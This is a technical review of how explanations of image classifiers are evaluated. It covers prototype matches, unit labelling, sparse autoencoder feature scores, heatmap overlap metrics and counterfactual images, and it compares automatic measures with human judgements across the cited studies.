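One network classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when photographs of the same 100 species were compressed as in training, and 44.8% when none were compressed. The photographs of the other species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from those 100 species. If accuracy was about equal across species in the first test, it must have fallen to roughly 10% for those 100 in the second. The network had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, but its explanations showed only pairs of similar-looking bird parts.

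Compressing images at random during training, regardless of species, removed most of this effect. The same network then classified 76.3% of uncompressed photographs correctly, and its similarity scores still varied, but less than before. This experiment is good evidence that a convincing match can hide the real reason for a prediction. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the researchers added the clue themselves. They also judged for themselves that the two versions look alike, without testing this with participants.

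### Explaining which property matched

One response is to accept that networks and people compare patches differently and to tell users what the network compared. Nauta and colleagues do this by altering one property of an image at a time. They change its hue, reduce its saturation or contrast, bend its shapes, or smooth its texture. For each change, they calculate

importance = similarity before the change − similarity after it

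Suppose a patch has a similarity of 3.0 to a prototype. If the similarity drops to 2.9 when the hue changes and to 1.8 when the texture is smoothed, the importance of hue is 0.1 and that of texture is 1.2. Averaging these importance scores over the training images, with more weight for images that match the prototype well, gives a general description of the prototype.

These descriptions corrected misreadings that a user would probably have made from the patches alone. One prototype appears to show webbed feet, but hue was by far its most important property, and the closest matches from other species had red feet. Another seems to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and it also matched birds with dark and light stripes around a black eye.

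The method covers only five properties, and the changes overlap, since smoothing the texture can also alter a shape. Nauta and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions help people predict what the network will do. They claim that the scores don't differ significantly between training and test images, but the tiny p-values they report would normally indicate a significant difference.

A vision-language model could instead describe a match in ordinary words, for example as a head with orange and blue colouring. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on part-prototype models, warns that such a description only shows what the vision-language model finds in the patch. Altering the image, by contrast, tests the network that made the match.

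### Letting users split a mixed prototype

Another response is to change the network until its prototypes suit the person using it. Michalski and colleagues built YoursProtoP to do this. It works with PIP-Net, which shows each prototype as its ten best-matching patches. In one of their examples, a prototype mixes throats and heads of different colours.

A user who finds such a prototype marks some of its patches as A and others as B. The system copies the prototype, along with its weights for each class, and freezes the rest of the network. It trains the original to respond to the A patches, the copy to respond to the B patches, and both not to respond to patches that belong to other prototypes. It then adjusts the class weights of both. This changes how the network classifies images, so the new explanation still describes the real calculation, which it would not do if the system only relabelled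 the patches on the screen.

Checking hundreds of prototypes by hand would take too long, so the system suggests candidates. It looks for prototypes whose patches form separate groups and puts those with the least similar groups first. But it measures similarity with the network's own embeddings. If the network places red heads and striped heads close together, the system may not suggest a prototype that mixes them, even though people and the network disagree most in such cases.

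Michalski and colleagues report that splitting prototypes made them more consistent without reducing accuracy. They tested this on computer-generated birds and in a user study with photographs of birds, cars and pets. Participants in the user study checked whether a prototype was mixed, selected what to separate, and judged the new prototypes. They knew the purpose of the split, which may have made them more generous. They judged whether a prototype's patches belonged together, which doesn't test whether the network's similarity scores match human judgements.

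Users can also give feedback on whether a prototype should exist at all. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net for skin lesions that had learned a prototype for coloured patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. The patches are obviously not evidence about the lesion itself, so removing the prototype makes sense. In other cases, the network may rely on a detail that seems irrelevant to people but is a valid clue, and removing that prototype lowers accuracy. Users can also damage a network with careless or malicious feedback.

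### Have newer networks closed the gap?

The newer networks do better on part annotations, as PIP-Net's purity and the consistency scores of Huang and colleagues' version show. Some also address the causes of bad matches. PIP-Net trains on two altered versions of each image and learns to give both the same prototype scores. Nauta and Seifert see this as an indirect way of building in human perception, since people would ignore the alterations. They add that the alterations could include noise and compression, which might help with the problems that Hoffmann and colleagues found. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so users can tell whether colour caused a match.

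Elhadri and colleagues nevertheless say the gap between the networks' similarity scores and human perception is unresolved. Their review covers 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025, of which 45 propose or apply methods and only three are analyses. They found no agreement on how to evaluate the explanations and note that, because of the cost, researchers rarely test them with experts on real tasks.

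The review still takes the size of the gap from HIVE, which tested networks from 2019 and 2021. Newer networks may match human judgements better, but higher purity can't show this, because ten patches of the same body part may not look alike.

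## Are labels or people the better test of what a unit represents?

A prototype comes with a stored picture, but an ordinary unit only gives a number for each image, called its activation. To find out what a unit represents, researchers can check whether the images with the highest activations match a name in an annotated dataset, or ask people whether those images belong together. Labels are better for testing whether a unit follows a category that the dataset already names, while people are better for testing whether anyone can understand the unit. The most informative experiments have people predict the unit's activations, because their answers can then be checked against the actual activations rather than against a label or someone's opinion.

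### Matching units to names

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names units automatically. It uses images in which annotators have outlined and named things such as objects and textures. It compares these outlines with the areas where a unit is active, and gives the unit the name with the best overlap. Researchers can then compare networks by how many of their units get a name. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) note that the method needs a large set of annotations. They also call it an indirect measure of interpretability, because it checks how well units match concepts that somebody expected.

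Their own system, SemanticLens, also needs a list of names, but these are phrases, so nobody has to outline anything in the images. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a unit most and crops each one to the part that activated it. A version of CLIP turns the crops into embeddings, and SemanticLens averages them and finds the phrase whose embedding is closest to the average. If no phrase is closer than an empty one, the unit gets no name.

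Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the units that a ResNet-50 uses to recognise the ImageNet class "ox", and some units got no name. The researchers looked at these units' top images and found one unit for palm trees, one for watermarks and one for Indian people, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. Anyone checking the classifier would want to know about these units, since none of them responds to the animal. But a score based on the number of named units would count all three as uninterpretable. A longer list of names would help, but the researchers had to look at the images to learn that "palm tree" was missing.

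### Testing features with class labels

Many recent tests concern learned features instead of single neurons, because a neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It turns an embedding v into a longer list φ(v) in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list as v̂. The simplest version learns by minimizing

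loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in the list, which discourages having many nonzero numbers, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each position in the list is a feature, and researchers describe it by its top images, as they do for any other unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) expanded the 768 numbers of CLIP's last layer into 3,072 features, of which about 20 are active for a typical image.

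Researchers often use class labels to judge how well an autoencoder has separated the concepts. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, use two such tests on ImageNet. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier that may use only a few features, and its accuracy is the score. Targeted probe perturbation picks ten classes at random and sets the features that matter for them to zero. The score is

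score = u × f

where u is the share of its accuracy that the classifier keeps on the other classes, and f is the share that it loses on the chosen ten. (Both shares leave out the accuracy that remains when all features are zero.) If the classifier keeps 90% on the other classes and loses 80% on the chosen ones, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

These scores are useful to someone who wants to find or remove a class, but they can be low for a feature that people understand easily. The palm tree unit also matters for the classes "thatch", "bell cote" and "swim trunk", so setting it to zero to remove "ox" would probably harm those classes too and reduce u. Dreyer and colleagues found a similar case when they compared two ResNet-50s. One had a unit for a mop-like texture, which it used to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a similar coat. The other ResNet-50, trained for longer, had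 a unit for the dog alone. A class-based test would favour the dog unit, although people might recognise the mop texture just as easily.

Dhimoila and colleagues also ran a study with people, but it tested a different score, which measures whether features in two networks correspond. Participants saw the top images of a feature in one network and chose which of two sets of images came from the matching feature in the other. When the score was high, the odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times those for networks that had not been trained to correspond. This supports using the score to match features, but the study did not evaluate the two class-based tests as measures of a single network's features. They acknowledge that the quality of those features remains unverified.

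### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested units with people instead of labels. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, and on the other side nine that activated it least. Between them were two new images, and participants had to choose the one that activated the unit more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

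The network determines the right answer here, so someone who finds the nine images coherent but misunderstands what they have in common can still choose wrongly. A study in which people only judge whether images look alike would not reveal this mistake.

The experiment covered 767 units in nine networks, and more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses. Participants had to pass practice trials, and Zimmermann and colleagues excluded anyone who failed check questions with obvious answers or responded too quickly. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images paired with text.

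The size of the network made no practical difference, as people scored about 80% on all nine, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. People scored slightly lower on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Networks that classified more accurately, or whose decisions were more like people's, did not have clearer units either. For the networks that allowed it, the researchers also replaced the photographs with synthetic images, which a program had adjusted to activate the unit as strongly as possible. In every network tested this way, the synthetic images helped participants less than the photographs did.

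The 80% applies to the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images come from the extremes of the unit's range. Suppose that a unit responds to red and that its nine top images all show red birds. A participant who thinks it responds to birds will still choose correctly if the new image is another red bird, but will choose wrongly between a red car and a grey bird. Such a choice is more likely when the new images activate the unit less extremely. Zimmermann and colleagues report that scores fell sharply when they made the task harder in this way.

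Even a perfect score would not show that a unit represents a single thing. If its top images show four cats and five cars, people can predict its response well by matching a new cat to the cats and a new car to the cars, but they would be wrong to call it a cat unit.

### Replacing the participants with a perceptual metric

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, put the cost of Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment at $12,000. They automated the task with LPIPS, the perceptual metric trained on judgements of distorted patches. For each of the two new images, the program finds the most similar of the nine top images:

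closeness(x) = the largest of sim(x, x₁), sim(x, x₂), …, sim(x, x₉)

The program then chooses the new image that is more similar to its best match. If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.4, it chooses the image with 0.7. Only the best match counts, so the program can also score perfectly on the unit for cats and cars.

Klindt and colleagues checked the program by comparing its choices with the participants' for a ResNet-50. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 for units in early layers and was weaker for later ones. LPIPS measures how alike two images look, so this pattern makes sense if early units respond mostly to colours and textures and later ones to kinds of object.

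For their main analysis, Klindt and colleagues used a second measure, the average similarity among a unit's top five images. This one can detect the mixture of cats and cars, because most cats look unlike most cars. They found directions in the embedding by grouping similar activation patterns, then used the measure to compare these directions with single neurons. The directions had more coherent top images.

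Klindt and colleagues ran the automated choice task with three definitions of similarity: average colour, LPIPS and whether two images have the same class label. Directions beat neurons with all three, but their advantage was largest with colour and smallest with labels. These results come from an early layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, while the human answers used for validation concern a network trained on ImageNet.

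### A score for features that respond to one thing

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. Pach and colleagues measure this with a monosemanticity score, which does not need labels. They pass a large set of images through a second network, the encoder, and calculate the cosine similarity sₙₘ between the embeddings of images n and m. They also rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The weight of a pair is the product of its two rescaled activations, aₙ × aₘ, and the score is the weighted average

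score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

over all pairs of different images. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but the paper describes a weighted average, and only that version fits the scores it reports.)

Suppose two photographs of parrots activate a feature at 1.0 and 0.8, and a photograph of a ruler activates it at 0.1. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is (0.72 + 0.01 + 0.008) / 0.98, or about 0.75. The ruler has little effect on the score because it activates the feature only weakly.

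To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set of images looked more alike and more focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 such questions, each decided by the majority of three answers, people chose the higher-scoring unit 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

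The 79% figure would hold if small and large differences in score were equally common, but most features have low scores. In the autoencoder with 3,072 features, the average was about 0.2, so two features picked at random will often have similar scores, and agreement for such pairs will be lower. The score is therefore better at separating clear features from muddled ones than at ranking features of similar quality.

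Features can also score higher on clarity while preserving less of what the network represents. With only one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the rebuilt embeddings captured just 31% of the variation in the originals. With 50, the average score fell to 0.07 and the share rose to 75%.

### Does the result depend on the borrowed encoder?

The score measures similarity with another network, an image encoder, which raises a problem of circularity. If the encoder groups photographs by background texture, for example, a unit that responds to background texture will look monosemantic even if people see nothing in common among the photographs. Pach and colleagues calculated the score with two encoders, DINOv2 and a smaller version of CLIP. The table gives average scores for CLIP's last layer and for the better of two autoencoders with 3,072 features.

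| Units | Scored with DINOv2 | Scored with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.23 | 0.62 |

The autoencoder scores higher with both encoders, but a score of 0.48 would be excellent with one and ordinary with the other. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) explain why in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 for the version of CLIP they tested, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3. CLIP's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated photographs get a high similarity. Scores calculated with CLIP were the highest regardless of which network the features came from, so the inflation does not require the two networks to share any features.

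Another reason for caution about the low scores of ordinary neurons is how the score is calculated. With DINOv2, the best and worst neurons in CLIP's last layer both scored 0.01. Neurons usually activate at least slightly for almost every image, so nearly every pair of images probably has a substantial weight after rescaling. The score is then close to the average similarity of all images, even if the neuron's top 16 images look alike. Autoencoder features avoid this because they are zero for most images, so the scoring method may account for part of their advantage.

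The human answers are a better test of circularity. Most of the units in the user study came from CLIP, so if the CLIP encoder favoured features specific to CLIP, its scores should match people's choices less often than DINOv2's do. Both encoders matched people's choices on about four in five pairs. Using a related network did not noticeably worsen the ranking of units, at least on these pairs.

Both encoders could still share a preference that people lack. Pairs on which the encoders disagree would be more informative. Other researchers could find these pairs in the data that Pach and colleagues planned to release, which contains both scores for every pair.

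The same problem affects another of their experiments. They forced single CLIP features to a high value inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, which changed its answers. Forcing up a "pencil" feature, for instance, made it write about pencils. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output. But to measure the effect across many features, they compared LLaVA's answers with each feature's top images using CLIP embeddings, so both the features and the measure of success came from CLIP.

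### Shared and distinctive features

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the outside encoder. Drawing on Tversky's model, they treat each image as the set of autoencoder features that are active for it. The similarity of two images is the number of features they share, divided by the number active for at least one of them. If one image activates "wing", "beak", "feather" and "sky", and another activates "wing", "beak", "feather" and "branch", they share three of five features and their similarity is 0.6. A unit's score is the average similarity between images that activate it.

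For features from DINOv3, the new score ranked units much as the monosemanticity score did, with correlations above 0.75 for 16 of 18 autoencoders. For features from CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The two scores differed, for example, on a DINOv3 feature that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The new score placed it below a feature for islands and musical instruments, while the monosemanticity score placed it above.

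Filus and Pokuciński did not run a user study, so it is unknown which score matches people's judgments better. Their functional test used class labels. They trained a classifier on each autoencoder's features, removed the features that mattered most for a class, and measured how much accuracy fell on that class. Removing a single feature reduced accuracy more for autoencoders with higher average scores. This correlation was stronger for the new score than for the other score with CLIP (0.78 against 0.72), but weaker with DINOv3 (0.84 against 0.88) and BLIP2 (0.72 against 0.82). Each correlation is based on only 18 autoencoders. Those that allowed few active features per image tended to have both higher scores and larger accuracy losses, so sparsity may explain some of the correlation.

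Neither the new score's measure of similarity nor the one it replaces comes from people. If a network had features for traces of JPEG compression, two unrelated photographs could count as similar because both activate them. The score also relies on images of one concept having similar surroundings, which is plausible for wings and beaks but not for watermarks. The watermark unit that Dreyer and colleagues found matters for terriers, bulletproof vests and safes. Photographs of these have little else in common, so the unit would probably score low even though its concept is obvious.

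A score based on embeddings of whole photographs has the same problem. SemanticLens reduces it by cropping a unit's top images before comparing them, which may remove most of the terrier and the safe. Its clarity measure is the plain average of the cosine similarities between the crops.

### What if the embedding beats the participants?

Dreyer and colleagues compared their automatic measures with the judgements of more than 218 crowd workers and found correlations above 0.74. Results from newer and more capable versions of CLIP tended to match human judgements more closely. In another task, participants saw the top images for three concepts and picked the outlier. The automatic measures often did better than the participants, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest that such measures may be more reliable than people. But they add that crowd workers often hurry to earn more, so the participants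 may not have done their best.

A measure can be more accurate than people only if the correct answer is defined by something other than their answers. In the THINGS triplets, the human choice was the correct answer. In the outlier task, a disagreement could mean that participants were careless, that they compared the images in a different but reasonable way, or that the images share something that an embedding contains and people can't see. In the last case, the automatic measure would be right about the unit but wrong about whether people can understand it.

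Researchers can tell these cases apart by raising pay and making attention checks stricter. If that removes the difference, carelessness was the cause. If careful participants still agree on a different outlier, they are seeing a different similarity among the images. If they can't agree on any answer, the concept is probably unclear to people, even if its images cluster tightly in the embedding.

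The choice between people and embeddings also affects conclusions about whole networks. By SemanticLens's measures, popular networks differ strongly, and the more extensively trained of two ResNet-50s has clearer units. But Zimmermann and colleagues' participants did about equally well on all nine networks they were tested on. The studies used different layers, and the easy version of the prediction task may have hidden real differences. The embeddings may also detect differences that don't help anyone predict a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues have published their participants' responses, so researchers could calculate the clarity of the same 767 units and check whether participants predicted the clearer ones better.

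## How does the gap affect tests of heatmaps and counterfactual images?

A unit's description draws on many photographs, but a heatmap or a counterfactual image explains a prediction about a single photograph. Researchers usually score a heatmap by how well it covers the labelled object, and a counterfactual image by whether the prediction changes and how little the pixels change. Neither score measures what people see as similar. A heatmap can score well without showing how two lookalike classes differ, and a counterfactual image can score well even when people see no change.

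### Overlap with the labelled object

Some image datasets include a box around each labelled object, or a mask that marks its exact pixels. Costa, Moura and Alvim (2026), in *How Can One Choose the Best CAM-Based Explainability Method*, describe intersection over union, or IoU, as the most common way to score a heatmap against such an annotation:

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

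Suppose the box around a deer covers 3,000 pixels, the highlighted region covers 2,000, and 1,500 pixels lie in both. Together they cover 3,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 = 3,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,500 / 3,500, or about 0.43, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

A heatmap gives every pixel a value, so it has no edge, and the evaluator has to choose a cut-off and draw a box around the pixels above it. For one GradCAM heatmap of a chihuahua, Costa and colleagues got an IoU of 0.84 with a cut-off of 0.1, 0.82 with 0.2, and lower scores with the other cut-offs they tried. The best cut-off varies with the method and the image, so the choice can affect which method scores highest.

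Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, avoid the cut-off. They had ten people circle the areas of an image that best represent the object, so an area that all ten circled counts for more than one that only two did. The score is the average per-pixel difference between this map and the heatmap. But they also deleted everything outside the object's exact outline, to correct for unsteady hands. This removes any surroundings that people circled on purpose, such as the trees around a deer, so a heatmap gets no credit for highlighting them.

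Costa and colleagues tested which scores rank heatmaps as people do. Fifty people drew boxes around the dog in 17 chihuahua photographs, and the researchers combined the boxes into one map per photograph. They used 12 distance formulas to compare these maps with heatmaps from nine methods. Another 50 people chose the heatmap that best showed the important parts of each chihuahua. The two most successful formulas each came closest to the second group's ranking on only six photographs, and a version of IoU for graded values did so on four.

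GradCAM, one of the most widely used methods, came last with 54 of 850 votes. This result is misleading because a variant called X-GradCAM had the same distances as GradCAM on every photograph, and the researchers suspect a software bug caused this. If the two methods produced identical heatmaps, they split the vote, and their combined 109 votes would have put them fourth. The votes also measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because participants judged which parts of the dog mattered rather than which parts the classifier had used.

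### Two foxes, one box

ImageNet has separate classes for the red fox and the kit fox. The box around a fox is the same whichever label is right, so a heatmap's overlap with the box can't show what separates the two classes.

Suppose a network tells two classes apart by their ears, which cover 600 of the 10,000 pixels in the box. A heatmap that fills the box gets an IoU of 1, while a more precise heatmap that marks only the ears gets 0.06. Even the second heatmap doesn't show what about the ears mattered. The heatmaps for both classes would highlight the ears, which look much alike. This may be one reason Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relation between such box scores and how well people judged predictions.

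### Can people learn to predict the classifier?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* reports a more direct test of whether heatmaps help. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Six groups also saw heatmaps while studying, with a different heatmap method for each group. A baseline group saw none, and a control group saw maps of visually prominent areas, made without the classifier. Nobody saw a heatmap during the test, so participants had to learn a rule they could apply to new images.

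The researchers scored usefulness as a ratio:

utility = accuracy after studying with heatmaps / accuracy after studying without them

In the second session of one experiment, people who had studied GradCAM heatmaps predicted 85.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 66.2% in the baseline group, a ratio of 1.29. The final utility score summarizes the ratios from all three sessions, and a score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

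The three experiments each used two classes. In the first, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape, and the third used red foxes and kit foxes. In the husky and fox experiments, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so participants who just named the right animal would score 50%. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks.

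| Classes | Utility of the six methods | Methods significantly better than no heatmap | Similarity of highlighted regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | 1.06 to 1.34 | 3 | 0.24 to 0.31 |
| Two leaf families | 1.05 to 1.13 | 3 | 0.28 to 0.44 |
| Red fox and kit fox | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0 | 0.38 to 0.41 |

Heatmaps helped with the first two pairs but not with the foxes. The researchers checked whether the quality of the heatmaps explained the difference. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's score fell. They measured complexity by how well a heatmap compressed as a JPEG file. Neither measure explained why heatmaps failed on the foxes, and the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful overall.

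The last column of the table offers a better explanation. For each method, the researchers cut out the regions it highlighted most strongly in the two classes and measured how alike those regions looked. Heatmaps tended to be less useful when the regions looked more alike. This makes sense because knowing where to look is enough to tell the classes apart if one has snow there and the other has grass, but not if both have a fox's ear.

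### What LPIPS can say about the foxes

No participant judged how alike the highlighted regions looked. The researchers estimated it as 1 minus the LPIPS distance. At each position in several layers of its network, LPIPS calculates

difference = w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + … + wₚ(aₚ − bₚ)²

where a and b are the two images' lists of activations, scaled to length 1. It averages these differences over all positions in a layer, then adds up the layers. The weights w come from its calibration on human judgements.

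Those judgements were about distorted versions of the same patch, whereas the ears of two foxes come from different photographs. LPIPS may be a poorer guide to similarity across photographs, and it did much worse than people on Wang and colleagues' difficult triplets.

The result is also a correlation based on three pairs of classes. The pairs differ in more than the similarity of the highlighted regions. For example, the husky and fox experiments used different networks. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, is an exception among the leaves. The regions it highlighted had a similarity of 0.41, higher than for most methods on the foxes, but it still helped people significantly, with a utility of 1.11. A stronger test would use one network and many pairs of classes that people had rated for similarity.

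In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) tries to show users more than a location. He presents CRAFT, a method that extracts the visual concepts a classifier uses and estimates how important each one is. People still have to work out from pictures what a concept is, so concepts raise the same questions as units.

### A changed prediction and a small distance

A counterfactual image can show what a heatmap leaves out. If widening a fox's ears changes the prediction from "red fox" to "kit fox", the user learns that ear width affects the classifier's prediction.

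Evaluators usually ask whether the prediction changed and whether the new image stayed close to the old one. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, combine the two tests in one rule:

success = 1 if N(x) ≠ N(x′) and d(x, x′) < t, otherwise 0

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, N the classifier, d a distance and t the largest distance allowed. Two common choices for d are L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

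An image can pass both tests even if nobody can see what changed. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of about 3.9, and a person is unlikely to notice. Repainting a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, roughly the size of an ear, changes only 4,800 values. If each changes by 0.5, people can see the change, and the L2 distance is about 35, roughly nine times as large.

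Researchers call an image with such a small, misleading change an adversarial example. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that adversarial examples and counterfactual images come from the same calculation, a search for a nearby image with a different prediction. How the search measures distance largely determines whether it finds wider ears or invisible noise.

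We still learn something true about the classifier from the invisible change, because it does alter the classifier's answer. But a user who compares the two images sees the same red fox twice, once with the answer "kit fox", and can't tell what made the difference.

### What people change when they edit an image

Algorithms that look for the smallest change rest on the assumption that people would want a small change too. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, compared the algorithms' changes with edits made by people. They trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and chose 50 of the 107 test images that it got wrong. For each image, 42 computer science students saw the wrong answer and the right one, such as a 5 that the network had read as a 3, and used a digital pen and eraser to help the network read it correctly. Half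 of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes.

Four algorithms produced counterfactuals for the same digits. Min-Edit searches for the smallest change to the pixels that gives the right answer. CEM-PN and VLK also try to keep the image similar to real digits, and VLK pulls it towards typical members of the new class. Revise searches among images that a second network can generate.

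People made significantly larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK on both L1 and L2. Revise made larger changes than people on L1 and about the same on L2. Students who had to keep their changes small made smaller ones than the other students, but still larger ones than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK.

People's edits also produced more typical digits. The researchers ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaged its confidence in the new class. The average was 0.94 for people's edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms'. People's edits were also closest to a set of prototypes of the right class, as measured by the cosine of gradients. But Revise and VLK did better on a measure of whether an image lies among real digits in pixel space.

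In a small pilot with five people and 30 rough drawings, the network had classified one drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the algorithms that found a counterfactual changed a few pixels in ways nobody would notice.

These results are good evidence that the algorithms don't edit images as people do. They are weaker evidence about which explanations people prefer, because participants made their own images but didn't compare them with the algorithms' images. Someone who can't calculate where the network would change its answer has good reason to make the digit unmistakable. Participants were also asked to repair a mistake, so the new class was always the true one. People might edit differently if they had to turn a clear 5 into a 3.

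The researchers combined everyone's edits of a digit into one average image before comparing it with the algorithms' versions. This average image can't be farther from the original than the individual edits are on average, so averaging doesn't undermine the finding about size. But an average of many people's digits may look more typical than most of the individual ones, which could exaggerate the finding about typicality.

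### Do the standard metrics predict people's ratings?

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 participants to rate 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. They also calculated seven standard metrics for the same counterfactuals, including the number of features changed, the size of the change and the distance to real examples. The metrics' correlations with the ratings were generally weak and differed strongly between datasets. Combining more metrics did not reliably predict the ratings any better.

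The study's three datasets were tables of facts about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, not images. Participants saw the original and altered values side by side with the changes highlighted, so every change was visible. The study supports doubts about the metrics in general, but it can't show how well they work for images, where the problem could be worse.

The design also made strong correlations hard to find. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. All the counterfactuals came from one method, which Delaney and colleagues call VLK, and people rated most of them about equally. The average rating was 2.10 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which left little variation for any metric to predict. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric good enough to replace human ratings should still have produced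 a large correlation.

### Building counterfactuals with a perceptual distance

If pixel distance favors invisible changes, one remedy is to use a distance that reflects human vision. Zaher and colleagues compute such a distance from the activations of a robust network, one trained to resist adversarial changes. Small changes that would fool an ordinary network should have little effect on these activations.

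Their method, PCG, starts with the original image and a real image of the target class. A generator, which is a network that produces realistic images, creates a series of steps between them. PCG adjusts the steps to reduce the total

cost = Σ wₖ ‖hₖ(next image) − hₖ(current image)‖²

over all steps and all selected layers k, where hₖ is the robust network's activations in layer k and wₖ corrects for the layer's size. PCG then pulls the end of the path back towards the original for as long as the classifier still gives the target class. For a cat, the result should be a dog that resembles the cat in other respects.

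The researchers compared PCG with four older methods on photographs of animal faces. For every distance in the table, lower is better.

| Method | What keeps the image close | Prediction changed | L2 distance | LPIPS | Robust LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise | Pixel distance | 98% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| VSGD | No distance | 92% | 1.49 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| RSGD | Pixel distance, adapted to the generator | 96% | 1.32 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
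| RSGD-C | The classifier's own activations | 94% | 1.45 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| PCG | A robust network's activations | 95% | 1.14 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Revise scores best on both of the usual tests, since it changes the most predictions and has the smallest L2 distance. Yet Zaher and colleagues judge every Revise image they show to be adversarial, with no meaningful change of class. On LPIPS, Revise ranks fourth and PCG ranks first.

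LPIPS relies on an ordinary network that adversarial changes can also fool, so Zaher and colleagues add a robust version. RSGD stays much closer to the original image than Revise when measured with ordinary LPIPS, but the two are about equal when measured with the robust version. The choice of perceptual distance can therefore change how the methods compare.

PCG has an advantage when methods are scored with a robust distance, because it minimizes one. The researchers reduced this problem for some of their other measures by scoring images with different networks from the ones PCG uses. But they collected no human judgements, so they did not test whether people see a cat turn into a dog, or whether people see smaller changes with PCG than with the other methods.

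### Should people find the change plausible?

PCG's images may also be unfaithful to the classifier they are meant to explain. That classifier is an ordinary one, which may depend on faint details that have no effect on a robust network. Because PCG favours changes that affect the robust network, it may produce a convincing dog but miss the detail that would have changed the classifier's answer on its own.

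Kelly and colleagues similarly object that generators explain one opaque model with another. They argue that a counterfactual used to check a medical classifier doesn't have to look like a real disease. If a small, medically meaningless change makes the classifier report a tumour, the explanation should reveal it.

Their method starts with an image that the classifier calls healthy and finds the most similar image that it calls diseased. It then shifts the pixel values in a small rectangle of the healthy image towards those that led to the second diagnosis, until the classifier's answer changes. The researchers measure closeness with L2 while building the image because LPIPS is itself hard to interpret. They use LPIPS only afterwards, as one of four distances for scoring the results.

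On brain scans, the better of the two versions succeeded for 85% of images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. On photographs of skin lesions, it succeeded for 67% within 0.48. It beat the generators at small distances, but on skin lesions the generators did better under a looser limit. The choice of the distance limit t can therefore determine which method performs better, and LPIPS provides no basis for deciding how large a change is acceptable.

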